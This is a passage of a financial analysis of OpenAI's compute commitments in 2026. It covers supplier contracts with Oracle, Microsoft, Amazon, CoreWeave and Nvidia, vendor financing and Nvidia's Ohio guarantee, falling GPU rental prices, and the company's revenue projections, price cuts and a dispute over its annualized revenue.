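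The market had a sudden surplus by the end of November, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. 财联社 relays the article's finding that multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks. SpaceX cut its small-cluster price to between $10 and $12. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, said he had signed leases of three to five years at 20 percent below the average October price. Hourly rental prices on the platform Ornn fell less, by 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24.

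AI developers have also begun to give up capacity. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Anthropic has returned rented chips. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that brokers described a small but growing resale market to The Information. One well-known startup is reselling compute even though its AI business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. Such companies signed long contracts to secure chips and must keep paying rent after a training run ends.

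Part of the surplus is unrelated to demand from American AI companies. A new US export control order left chips meant for foreign buyers on the American market, at least for a while. 财联社 also names higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers. The delays mean that servers can go unsold even while compute is short, because OpenAI can't use a server until somebody has a building with enough power to run it. Broadcom has likewise said that land, power and finished buildings will determine when the Jalapeño capacity comes online.

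Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the price cut but said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. His company rents out computing power, so his word is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips connected in one place, and a startup with a few hundred to spare cannot supply that. The surplus would help OpenAI more with inference, which it can spread over many smaller sites.

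OpenAI shows no sign of cutting back. Its spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, according to The Information. Most likely, OpenAI was short of compute in September and still is for its largest projects, while small and medium-sized clusters have become easier to get.

Lower rents reduce the price of capacity OpenAI has yet to order, but not what it owes under fixed-price contracts. The investment firm Bernstein puts spending under the known contracts at $614 billion through 2030, if all go ahead as planned (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). This leaves $242 billion of the $856 billion. If all of that is rent OpenAI has not yet agreed, and it budgeted at last summer's prices, a lasting fall of 30 to 40 percent would save $73 billion to $97 billion, roughly a quarter to a third of the cash burn (own calculation). The actual saving is likely to be much smaller,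 because OpenAI may have signed contracts that Bernstein does not know about, and a company that feels short of compute will probably spend some of the savings on more of it.

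## The supply contracts and who pays to build the data centers

OpenAI has agreements with cloud companies, chipmakers and a data center developer, and it is planning its own site. Some of these agreements require it to pay a fixed sum, while others are closer to plans.

| Supplier | Capacity | Published value | Term | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6 gigawatts, mostly still in development | about $300 billion | 5 years | Signed contract |
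| Microsoft | not published | $250 billion | no timetable published | Commitment to buy cloud computing, at an unknown pace |
| Amazon | 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips, plus other computing | $138 billion | 8 years | Signed cloud agreement |
| CoreWeave | not published | about $22 billion | several years | Signed take-or-pay contracts |
| SB Energy (SoftBank), Ohio | 8 gigawatts, the first 0.8 by 2028 | rent not published | 20 years | Signed lease |
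| Nvidia | chips for 12 gigawatts, possibly 16 | about $600 billion | through 2030 | Partly signed, partly planned |
| AMD | chips for 6 gigawatts | not published | from late 2026 | Signed agreement, in stages |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips | not published | through 2029 | Outline agreement of 2025 |
| OpenAI's own site, Georgia | 3.2 gigawatts of electricity | $20 billion | power arrives 2028 to 2032 | Signed power contract |

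The Microsoft, Amazon and Georgia entries and Oracle's 6 gigawatts come from Eastmoney's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026). CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*, a note by credit analysts, describes the $300 billion contract as the main reason Oracle's order book jumped in 2025. The Ohio site's capacity comes from Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave announced their figures in 2025.

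How quickly OpenAI pays Microsoft the $250 billion greatly affects its cash burn, but the timetable is missing. OpenAI would pay $50 billion a year if it spread the payments evenly over five years, or $25 billion a year over ten.

Nvidia's figure is the least firm of the large ones. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the 12 gigawatts as OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments", so part of the $600 billion is business that Nvidia expects but has not signed. The 16-gigawatt figure also depends on Nvidia extending its part in the Ohio project.

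The site in Effingham County, Georgia, is the first data center for which OpenAI is leading design and development. OpenAI has bought the land and paid the local power company to reserve electricity, a fee that OpenAI's compute strategy chief, Sachin Katti, called considerable. The announced $20 billion works out to about $6 billion per gigawatt (own calculation), far below the roughly $50 billion per gigawatt that a finished data center costs with its chips. The $20 billion probably covers land, power and the first buildings.

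OpenAI had hoped to build data centers through Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and Middle Eastern investors. Eastmoney reports that the venture has struggled and that OpenAI has revived its own plans. It hired Brent Mayo, who had built data centers for Elon Musk, to lead construction and make sure its cloud partners finish on time.

### Why the contract values do not add up to $856 billion

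The Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Nvidia figures total about $1.31 trillion (own calculation). That sum includes many chips twice. Oracle buys Nvidia chips, installs them and charges OpenAI a rent that covers their price. The cost of those chips is therefore part of both Nvidia's $600 billion and Oracle's $300 billion, although OpenAI pays it only once, through the rent.

Without Nvidia, the total is about $710 billion, some of which is due only after 2030. If OpenAI pays Amazon in equal yearly amounts, about $55 billion of the $138 billion will be due after 2030. If it pays Oracle $60 billion a year from the middle of 2027, another $90 billion will be due after 2030. That leaves about $565 billion due through 2030, assuming OpenAI pays Microsoft in full by then (own calculation).

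This is not far from Bernstein's estimate of $614 billion for the known contracts. The rest of the $856 billion could include rent in Ohio, construction in Georgia, OpenAI's own chips and capacity it has not yet ordered. The AMD and Broadcom deals are hard to include in any such total because the companies announced the capacity in gigawatts but gave no prices, and because a cloud company might buy some of the chips and rent them to OpenAI.

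### The $1.4 trillion figure

Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI expected to put $1.4 trillion into AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2033. Investors were alarmed, and the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later told them privately that OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on compute through 2030. Eastmoney points out that her figure covers fewer years and only compute, so it was not necessarily a cut.

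The July presentation's total is smaller than Altman's, but its yearly average is higher. It projects $856 billion over five years, or $171 billion a year, while Altman's figure averages $156 billion a year over nine years (own calculation). If both measured the same thing, OpenAI would have at most $544 billion left for 2031 to 2033, or about $181 billion a year. Yearly spending would then probably have to fall after 2030, which seems unlikely for a company that expects to keep growing. More likely, the two figures measure different things. Altman's may count what it costs to build the data centers, whoever pays, while the July figure may count mostly what OpenAI pays to use them.

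### How supplier financing works

In supplier financing, a cloud, chip or data center company pays for equipment first and OpenAI pays for its use later. It usually goes like this:

1. OpenAI signs a contract to rent capacity for several years.
2. The supplier shows the contract to lenders and borrows against the expected rent, or sells shares.
3. A developer puts up the building, often with a loan of its own, and the supplier buys the chips.
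4. When the data center opens, OpenAI starts paying rent. The supplier uses the money for electricity, interest and loan repayments, and keeps the rest.
5. When the contract ends, the supplier or the developer still owns the site and must find a new tenant if OpenAI leaves.

Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion from selling shares in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in May (Oracle, 2026). TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* (2026) also lists loans to developers and hardware that customers supply as sources of funding for Oracle's sites.

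Oracle's financing includes "vendor financing", in which its own suppliers let it pay later. A server maker might therefore wait for Oracle's money while Oracle waits for OpenAI's. If OpenAI pays late, several companies can run short of cash.

In some of Oracle's large AI contracts, the customer instead pays for the chips in advance or buys them and supplies them to Oracle. By June 2026 this hardware came to $75 billion. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, had told analysts that when customers bring their own chips, Oracle "obviously doesn't have to incur any capital expenditures upfront", according to The Stack. Oracle does not name these customers in its results. If OpenAI is one of them, it spends some of its cash earlier than it would if it paid ordinary rent.

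### How spending can rise while the cash burn falls

Suppose OpenAI plans to buy one data center for $50 billion at the end of 2028, but then asks partners to build two instead. It will rent each for $10 billion a year for seven years, from the start of 2029. The table leaves out electricity and revenue.

| Billions of dollars (own calculation) | OpenAI buys one | Partners build two |
|---|---|---|
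| Cost of building | 50 | 100 |
| Cash OpenAI pays by the end of 2030 | 50 | 40 |
| Rent OpenAI owes after 2030 | 0 | 100 |
| Total OpenAI pays | 50 | 140 |

Construction spending doubles, but OpenAI's cash burn through 2030 falls by $10 billion. In return, OpenAI owes $100 billion after 2030 and does not own the data centers. It also pays $140 billion for facilities that cost $100 billion, because the partners have to pay interest and want a profit.

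By the end of 2030 the partners have spent $100 billion and received $40 billion. They will get the other $60 billion back only if OpenAI keeps paying or someone else buys or rents the buildings and chips.

Stan uses this mechanism to explain why OpenAI's planned compute spending rose during 2026 while its projected cash burn fell. It is probably only part of the reason. Most of the $856 billion is probably due in cash by the end of 2030, so higher expected revenue must also have helped.

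Some of the obligations last well beyond 2030. The Amazon agreement runs until about 2034. The data centers in Ohio open between 2028 and 2030, so a 20-year lease on the last of them would end around 2050. By the end of 2030, OpenAI will have paid at most three years of rent on the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the site. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) puts the lease at ten years, but Nvidia's announcement (2026) and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nvidia, both give 20.

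The Georgia site increases the projected cash burn through 2030 because OpenAI pays for the land and buildings up front. Owning more data centers would increase it further, but could save OpenAI money in the long run because it would no longer pay a supplier's profit.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

SB Energy will build, own and operate the Ohio campus, and OpenAI will rent it. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes it hard for SB Energy to borrow against OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years. Nvidia has therefore guaranteed up to $105 billion of the project.

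The main element is a residual value guarantee, a promise that a building will still be worth a certain amount if the tenant leaves. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes the terms in Nvidia's securities filing. Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to rent the site to another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell it. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI must reimburse it.

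Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed that a building is worth $10 billion. OpenAI defaults, no new tenant will pay the old rent, and SB Energy sells the building for $7 billion. Nvidia would pay SB Energy the $3 billion shortfall and could demand the same amount from OpenAI, but that claim would be worth little if OpenAI had gone bankrupt.

Nvidia says its support also includes "defined portions of lease and power payments", so Dina's headline goes a bit too far in saying that the guarantee covers buildings and not OpenAI. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that the limit covers several guarantees together, including ones for power and transmission lines. This helps explain why the limit comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt (own calculation), which is probably more than the buildings alone would cost.

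In July, Nvidia was in talks to back a $250 billion loan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, contrasts that amount with the $105 billion guarantee, but most of the difference is because the guarantee covers only the first 4.25 of 8 gigawatts. The same share of $250 billion would be about $133 billion, so only about $28 billion of the reduction comes from Nvidia promising less per gigawatt (own calculation). Nvidia can also take on the other 3.75 gigawatts later, which would presumably increase its exposure again.

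The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centers open. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, before the first one was ready, SB Energy would apparently be left with an unfinished site and no payment from Nvidia.

The $105 billion does not include the chips, which will probably cost more than the buildings. The July talks also covered possible Nvidia financing for $350 billion of chip purchases. Such a deal would expose Nvidia much more directly because chips, unlike buildings, lose their value within a few years.

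### Suppliers that invest in their customer

Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank had put $1 billion into the company a few months earlier (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*), so OpenAI is a part owner of its landlord. Nvidia, another part owner, will supply all the AI chips for the part of the site it guarantees.

Other suppliers have invested in OpenAI directly. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its Amazon cloud contract. Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each in the same funding round. AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys.

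Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of OpenAI shares, and OpenAI uses the money to rent data centers filled with $10 billion of that company's chips. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back as revenue. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it has in effect paid $3 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. It does well if the shares keep their value and loses only the $3 billion if they become worthless, provided it could not have sold those chips to anyone else.

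Such deals can be ordinary vendor finance. Carmakers lend money to their customers, and aircraft makers sometimes promise airlines a minimum resale price. The seller knows the product and can find another user for it more easily than a bank could. Nvidia's guarantee fits this pattern well, since the Ohio site would be useful to other AI companies and Nvidia would want to sell them chips for it.

The more worrying interpretation is that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Hong raises the concern that chip demand is partly artificial, and Axios expected the Ohio deal to revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble. There is a precedent from the late 1990s, when telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent young phone companies money to buy equipment from them. When the phone companies failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers.

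A useful test of the circular reading is how much of OpenAI's spending its own customers fund. Under the July presentation, OpenAI spends about $1.12 trillion over five years and earns $840 billion, so a quarter of the money has to come from elsewhere. For 2026, the presentation projected revenue of $36 billion. OpenAI's December forecast lowered that to $35 billion, with a cash burn of $45 billion. On either revenue figure, about 56 percent of what OpenAI spends in 2026 comes from savings, investors or lenders (own calculation). Suppliers provide only some of that money, but the circular reading is more accurate for 2026 than it would be for 2030 if revenue grows as planned.

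The deals look like sensible vendor finance if OpenAI earns the revenue it expects, but otherwise they look like artificial demand. They are becoming more common. In August, Nvidia announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). If outside investors put up most of that sum, Nvidia would rely less on its own money, but the pension funds and insurers that invest through such firms would take on more of the risk.

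### Oracle

Oracle probably depends more on OpenAI's payments than any other cloud company does. Its backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned, was $638 billion at the end of May 2026 and $664 billion at the end of August. If Oracle has billed little of the $300 billion contract so far, OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of the August figure (own calculation).

| Oracle, billions of dollars | Fiscal year 2026 (June 2025 to May 2026) | Latest quarter (June to August 2026) |
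|---|---|---|
| Contract backlog at the end of the period | 638 | 664 |
| Cash from operations | 32.0 | 23 |
| Free cash flow | −23.7 | −5 |

Oracle's results and its securities filing both show that the minus $23.7 billion is for the whole year, not for a single quarter as 鲍 and 张 report. Oracle was therefore burning cash about a quarter as fast as their article suggests.

Customer prepayments made Oracle's latest quarter look better than it was. Oracle spent $28.45 billion on data centers and equipment, or $17.97 billion after subtracting prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. If the other $10.5 billion arrived during the quarter and Oracle counted it as cash from operations, free cash flow without it would have been about minus $16 billion (own calculation). Prepayments bring in cash, but Oracle still has to deliver the computing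 that customers have paid for.

Sherwood News calculates that Oracle's capital spending in fiscal 2027 could reach $95 billion, up from $55.7 billion the year before. Oracle plans to pay $70 billion of this itself and expects customers to fund the rest.

On November 20, after raising another $20 billion, Oracle said it had all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, though it did not name any. Its shares rose as much as 3.3 percent in after-hours trading (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The new money brings Oracle's total to the roughly $40 billion it had planned to raise in fiscal 2027. But the November sale included debt, and Oracle had said in June that it did not expect to issue any more in 2026.

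"Fully funded" means that Oracle can pay to build the data centers, but OpenAI still has to pay to use them. In February, Oracle said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments. Oracle's shares closed lower that day (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*). In June, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) complained that Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket".

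Oracle expects positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028 and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. These targets leave limited room for late or reduced payments from OpenAI. If OpenAI owed $60 billion a year and paid three months late, Oracle would be $15 billion short for that quarter, three times its latest quarterly cash outflow. If OpenAI negotiated a 20 percent lower price, Oracle would lose $12 billion a year, or 40 percent of its fiscal 2029 target (own calculation). Oracle would still have the same debts and could save little on chips it had already bought.

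### CoreWeave

CoreWeave does little besides rent out AI computing, so it has no large older business to fall back on. Fortune reports that CoreWeave's backlog reached $104.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, excluding about $25 billion in new commitments from the start of the third quarter. Its free cash flow in the second quarter was minus $5.74 billion, according to 鲍 and 张.

Both figures have since grown. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts the backlog at $132.5 billion in the third quarter and free cash flow at about minus $7.5 billion. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances, more than its total operating cash flow, and expects another $9 billion in prepayments.

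CoreWeave plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times its expected revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its third-quarter interest expense was $846 million, or 23% of its $3.66 billion in revenue (own calculation).

If OpenAI has signed no new contracts with CoreWeave since 2025, it accounts for at most 17 percent of CoreWeave's backlog (own calculation). CoreWeave therefore depends much less on OpenAI than Oracle does, but it would find a missed payment harder to absorb. Its take-or-pay contracts would give it a strong case in court, but a lawsuit would not help it much in paying interest due the same month.

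### SoftBank and Nvidia

SoftBank could lose money on OpenAI both as a shareholder and as the owner of SB Energy. In Ohio, the two companies have to build at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation and spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid, according to Latham & Watkins. Much of that spending has to come before OpenAI pays rent, because the data centers cannot open without electricity.

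Nvidia's guarantee currently covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts, so SB Energy would carry the risk on the other 3.75 if it built them without an extension of the guarantee. SB Energy would also probably bear the cost of a renegotiation, because if it agreed to cut the rent to keep OpenAI as a tenant, no default would trigger a payment for the buildings' lost value.

Nvidia can afford a large loss more easily than the others, but its losses would tend to come at the same time. If OpenAI defaulted because demand for AI was weak, Nvidia would lose expected chip sales, its OpenAI shares would fall in value, and it might owe money on the guarantee. Other AI companies would also have spare capacity, so SB Energy would struggle to find a new tenant.

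### Resale and other ways out

If OpenAI stops paying, its suppliers can rent the capacity to others, as long as the market is strong. CoreWeave said in August that it was renting out even its older chips at prices last seen years ago. But rental prices fell in November, which shows how quickly this protection can weaken. If a supplier had to replace a five-year contract with one at 30 percent lower rent, it would lose the equivalent of a year and a half of the original rent (own calculation).

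Microsoft and Amazon face less risk than the specialist companies. They pay for most of their data centers with cash from their other businesses, and they have millions of cloud customers who could use some of the capacity. But a data center with tens of thousands of connected chips, built to train one company's models, is harder to fill with small customers.

OpenAI can also cut or delay some of its spending by declining to order later stages of the AMD and Broadcom plans, or by slowing down in Georgia, where it would lose at least the fee it paid to reserve power. The announcements of its cloud contracts mention no right to cancel early. Even so, a supplier that has borrowed tens of billions of dollars to serve OpenAI has good reason to accept later or smaller payments rather than force OpenAI into bankruptcy. OpenAI would have the most bargaining power with Oracle, which has the most to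 lose, and the least with a supplier whose chips have a waiting list.

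## How revenue is supposed to grow tenfold

The $350 billion forecast for 2030 is nearly ten times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. But sales rose quickly during 2026, so the company enters 2027 with annualized revenue above the 2026 total. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and would have to grow sevenfold from there to reach the forecast.

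OpenAI earns money from consumer subscriptions, business products, advertising, and software developers who pay to build its models into their own programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reproduces the best public forecast by product line, which dates from the third quarter of 2025, when OpenAI expected only $200 billion in revenue for 2030.

| Billions of dollars, forecast of 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
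|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Access for developers | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Agents | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| New products and free users | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 100 | 200 |

The ChatGPT line probably includes subscriptions that companies buy for their staff, so it can't be compared directly with today's split between consumers and businesses. Each group now supplies about half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

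The next table shows one way to reach $350 billion. In this scenario, businesses keep supplying half of revenue, advertising earns $15 a year from each of two billion users, and consumer subscriptions supply the rest. The $15 and two billion figures come from OpenAI's older projections.

| Billions of dollars (own calculation) | Autumn 2026, annualized | 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | 24 | 145 | 6 times |
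| Advertising | 1 | 30 | 30 times |
| Business products and developer access | 25 | 175 | 7 times |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 7 times |

### Consumer subscriptions

revenue = subscribers × monthly price × 12

金融界 reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users. If they pay $24 billion a year in total, that averages about $20 a month each (own calculation). The average for consumers could be higher, since some of the 100 million may be employees on company plans.

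Earning $145 billion a year from subscriptions at $20 a month would take about 600 million subscribers. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, paying and free, in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI was aiming for two billion, nearly a third of whom would have to pay. At $40 a month, it would need only 300 million subscribers, but the average price is more likely to fall as the number of users grows, because many of the people who don't use ChatGPT yet live in poorer countries.

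### Business products

revenue = employees with a subscription × price + work done by agents × price

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that most of the company's revenue now came from businesses (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). This fits 金融界's figure of "about half" if the true share is slightly above 50 percent.

Subscriptions for employees could hardly bring in $175 billion, because at $30 a month OpenAI would need to sell almost 490 million of them. Agents are a more likely source, since a company may pay much more for finished work than for a chatbot. If companies paid $10,000 a year per employee for agents that take over part of that employee's job, OpenAI would reach $175 billion with 17.5 million employees covered (own calculation). The revenue plan for 2030 therefore depends largely on agents doing a lot of paid work and on customers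 buying that work from OpenAI.

### Access for developers

revenue = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

Developers pay separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

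If a typical task uses four input tokens for each output token, the average price is $3.60 per million tokens on Sol and 18 cents on Luna. To earn $10 billion a year, OpenAI would have to process about 2.8 quadrillion tokens on Sol or 56 quadrillion on Luna (own calculation). Revenue from developers therefore depends heavily on which model they choose. If Luna becomes good enough for work that now needs Sol, OpenAI loses 95 percent of the revenue from each task that developers switch to Luna.

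### Advertising

revenue = users × ads each user sees × price per ad

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and announced in August that they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, Landymore reports. The 2025 forecast included $2 billion of revenue from new products and free users in 2026. Even if the annual rate of ad revenue doubled again between August and December, ads would bring in only about $0.8 billion in 2026 (own calculation), so this part of the business has probably started more slowly than OpenAI hoped.

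If advertisers pay $10 for every thousand ads shown, OpenAI would have to show a user about four ads a day to earn $15 a year, which seems tolerable. The 2025 forecast includes $60 billion in 2030 revenue from new products and free users, twice what two billion users would bring in at $15 each, though OpenAI was also counting on shopping commissions, and the $15 comes from an earlier projection than the $60 billion.

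OpenAI expected to keep 80 to 85 percent of this revenue after the cost of serving the users. Of the $15 a year from each free user, that leaves at most $3 for answering their questions. If, for illustration, a short answer costs a fiftieth of a cent, $3 would pay for about 40 answers a day (own calculation). OpenAI could achieve that margin if free users mostly ask small models short questions, but not if they get agents that work for hours.

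### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes as a rebound from slower growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes the increase to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

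Businesses contributed most of the increase in revenue. Friar, the finance chief, told investors that annualized revenue grew 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September, which means it rose from about $29 billion to $50 billion. Business revenue doubled over the same months. If it was half of the total in September, it rose by $12.5 billion and consumer revenue rose by about $8 billion (own calculation).

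Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that consumers added more revenue in those three months than in all of 2025, which looks doubtful. For that to be true, consumers would have to account for less than $8 billion of the roughly $14 billion rise in OpenAI's total annualized revenue during 2025, when ChatGPT brought in most of the company's revenue. The same story also contains the disputed $70 billion figure discussed below.

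### The price cuts

OpenAI cut its prices at least three times in the summer and early autumn of 2026. Caixin's *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6 降价开启美国大模型价格战* (2026) treats the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 as the start of a price war among American AI companies, although OpenAI at first limited the model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

| Date, 2026 | Price change |
|---|---|
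| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna 80 percent cheaper, GPT-5.6 Terra 20 percent cheaper |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol more than 20 percent cheaper, for three months |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna launch at half the price of their predecessors or less |

*OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports the July cuts, and *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (Reuters, 2026) reports the August one. If the September comparison is with the price after the July cut, Luna now costs at most a tenth of what it did in June (own calculation).

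Reuters linked the August cut to competition from Anthropic and Chinese models. Anthropic sells expensive models to companies, especially for programming, and OpenAI can win those customers by offering similar quality for less. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on rented chips. Any cloud company can sell access to them, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of the computing. OpenAI cannot charge much more than that for simple tasks that an open-weight model does equally well, such as extracting names from documents.

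OpenAI attributes its price cuts to lower costs. It said in July that GPT-5.6 had helped optimize the systems it runs on, and in September it credited better inference and caching, which means storing the results of processing a text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Competition may also have contributed, since a company without competitors could have kept the savings.

Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Anthropic responded by cutting prices 90 percent with Haiku 5.5, its small model, to match Luna. OpenAI's discount therefore no longer gives customers a reason to switch for the cheapest work, but OpenAI still earns less per token.

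### What happens when the price halves

Usage has to double to make up for a halved price, grow fivefold after an 80 percent cut, and grow tenfold after a 90 percent cut.

Profit also depends on the cost of inference. If OpenAI sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and each million costs $4 to produce, it keeps $600 of the $1,000 in revenue after inference costs.

| Own calculation | Before the cut | Price halves, cost stays the same | Price and cost both halve |
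|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Cost per million tokens | $4 | $4 | $2 |
| Millions of tokens sold | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of inference | $400 | $800 | $400 |
| Gross profit | $600 | $200 | $600 |
| Gross margin | 60 percent | 20 percent | 60 percent |

If the cost stays at $4 per million tokens, OpenAI now makes only $1 on each million, so it has to sell six times as many to earn the old profit of $600. If the cost were above $5, it would lose money on every sale.

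Business revenue doubled in the third quarter despite the cuts, so usage must have grown much faster than revenue. For example, if the average price fell by 40 percent, usage would have more than tripled. OpenAI released new models in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower prices. Its operating margin improved that quarter, which suggests it wasn't simply selling below cost to gain customers.

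Because prices are falling, usage has to grow much more than sevenfold for revenue to grow sevenfold and reach the 2030 target. If the average price halves every year for the next four years, usage has to grow about 112-fold (own calculation).

### The October dispute over annualized revenue

On September 29, Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion, and the next day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Bloomberg's figure doesn't confirm the Axios one, because it was a forecast and Axios was reporting sales at the time.

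News organizations disagree about where the September figure of nearly $70 billion came from. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that OpenAI indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) collects the other accounts. The Financial Times attributed the number to "attempts by OpenAI’s own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. A source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after Friar gave the 70 percent growth rate. The Information also said that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier reports.

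Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and the Reuters source both attribute the gap to the comparison with Anthropic, which counts the share of sales that cloud partners keep. But this difference may not account for the full gap. Anthropic's partners keep about 16 percent of what customers pay. If OpenAI's partners kept the same percentage and handled all its sales, adding their share would raise OpenAI's annualized revenue from $50 billion to only about $60 billion (own calculation).

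To get to $70 billion, the investor would have to include sales of which OpenAI keeps very little. These could include Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its own cloud customers, but OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from those around April, so it is hard to see why they should count toward its revenue.

A simpler explanation is that an investor applied Friar's 70 percent growth, which was measured from the end of June, to a mid-August figure. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that annualized revenue passed $40 billion by mid-August, and adding 70 percent gives $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion". A September figure of $70 billion would imply $41 billion at the end of June. That is implausible because second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is about $27 billion annualized, which makes $29 billion a plausible figure for the end of June (own calculation).

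Both explanations may be partly right, because the August figure reportedly still included the old Microsoft revenue. Either way, the $50 billion figure fits OpenAI's quarterly results much better. If OpenAI presented the $70 billion to investors as its own revenue, as Reuters reports, that would be a reason to distrust its other figures. If an investor miscalculated, OpenAI's main fault was letting a flattering number circulate for nine days while it was raising money.

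Even the $50 billion is partly a projection. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to an estimate of a year's usage based on recent data. This would explain how annualized revenue in September could be so far above the third quarter's $10 billion. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model, came out that month, and customers may have used it more while trying it out than they would over a normal year. OpenAI declined to comment when Forlini asked how it calculates the figure.

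### Flat sales since September

Annualized revenue barely changed in October and November and ended about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target, the Wall Street Journal reported in early December. That implies a target of about $62.5 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have produced almost exactly that by the end of November (own calculation), so OpenAI was probably using the same forecast internally that it gave investors in October. To meet that forecast, annualized revenue would have to grow 40 percent in December alone.

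The Journal's sources blame flat sales on the reception of GPT-6.2, released in mid-November, and on customers who have not increased their spending. The new model can explain only part of the problem, since sales had apparently been flat for six weeks before it came out. Google and Amazon also released models in late November and early December, too late to affect sales much.

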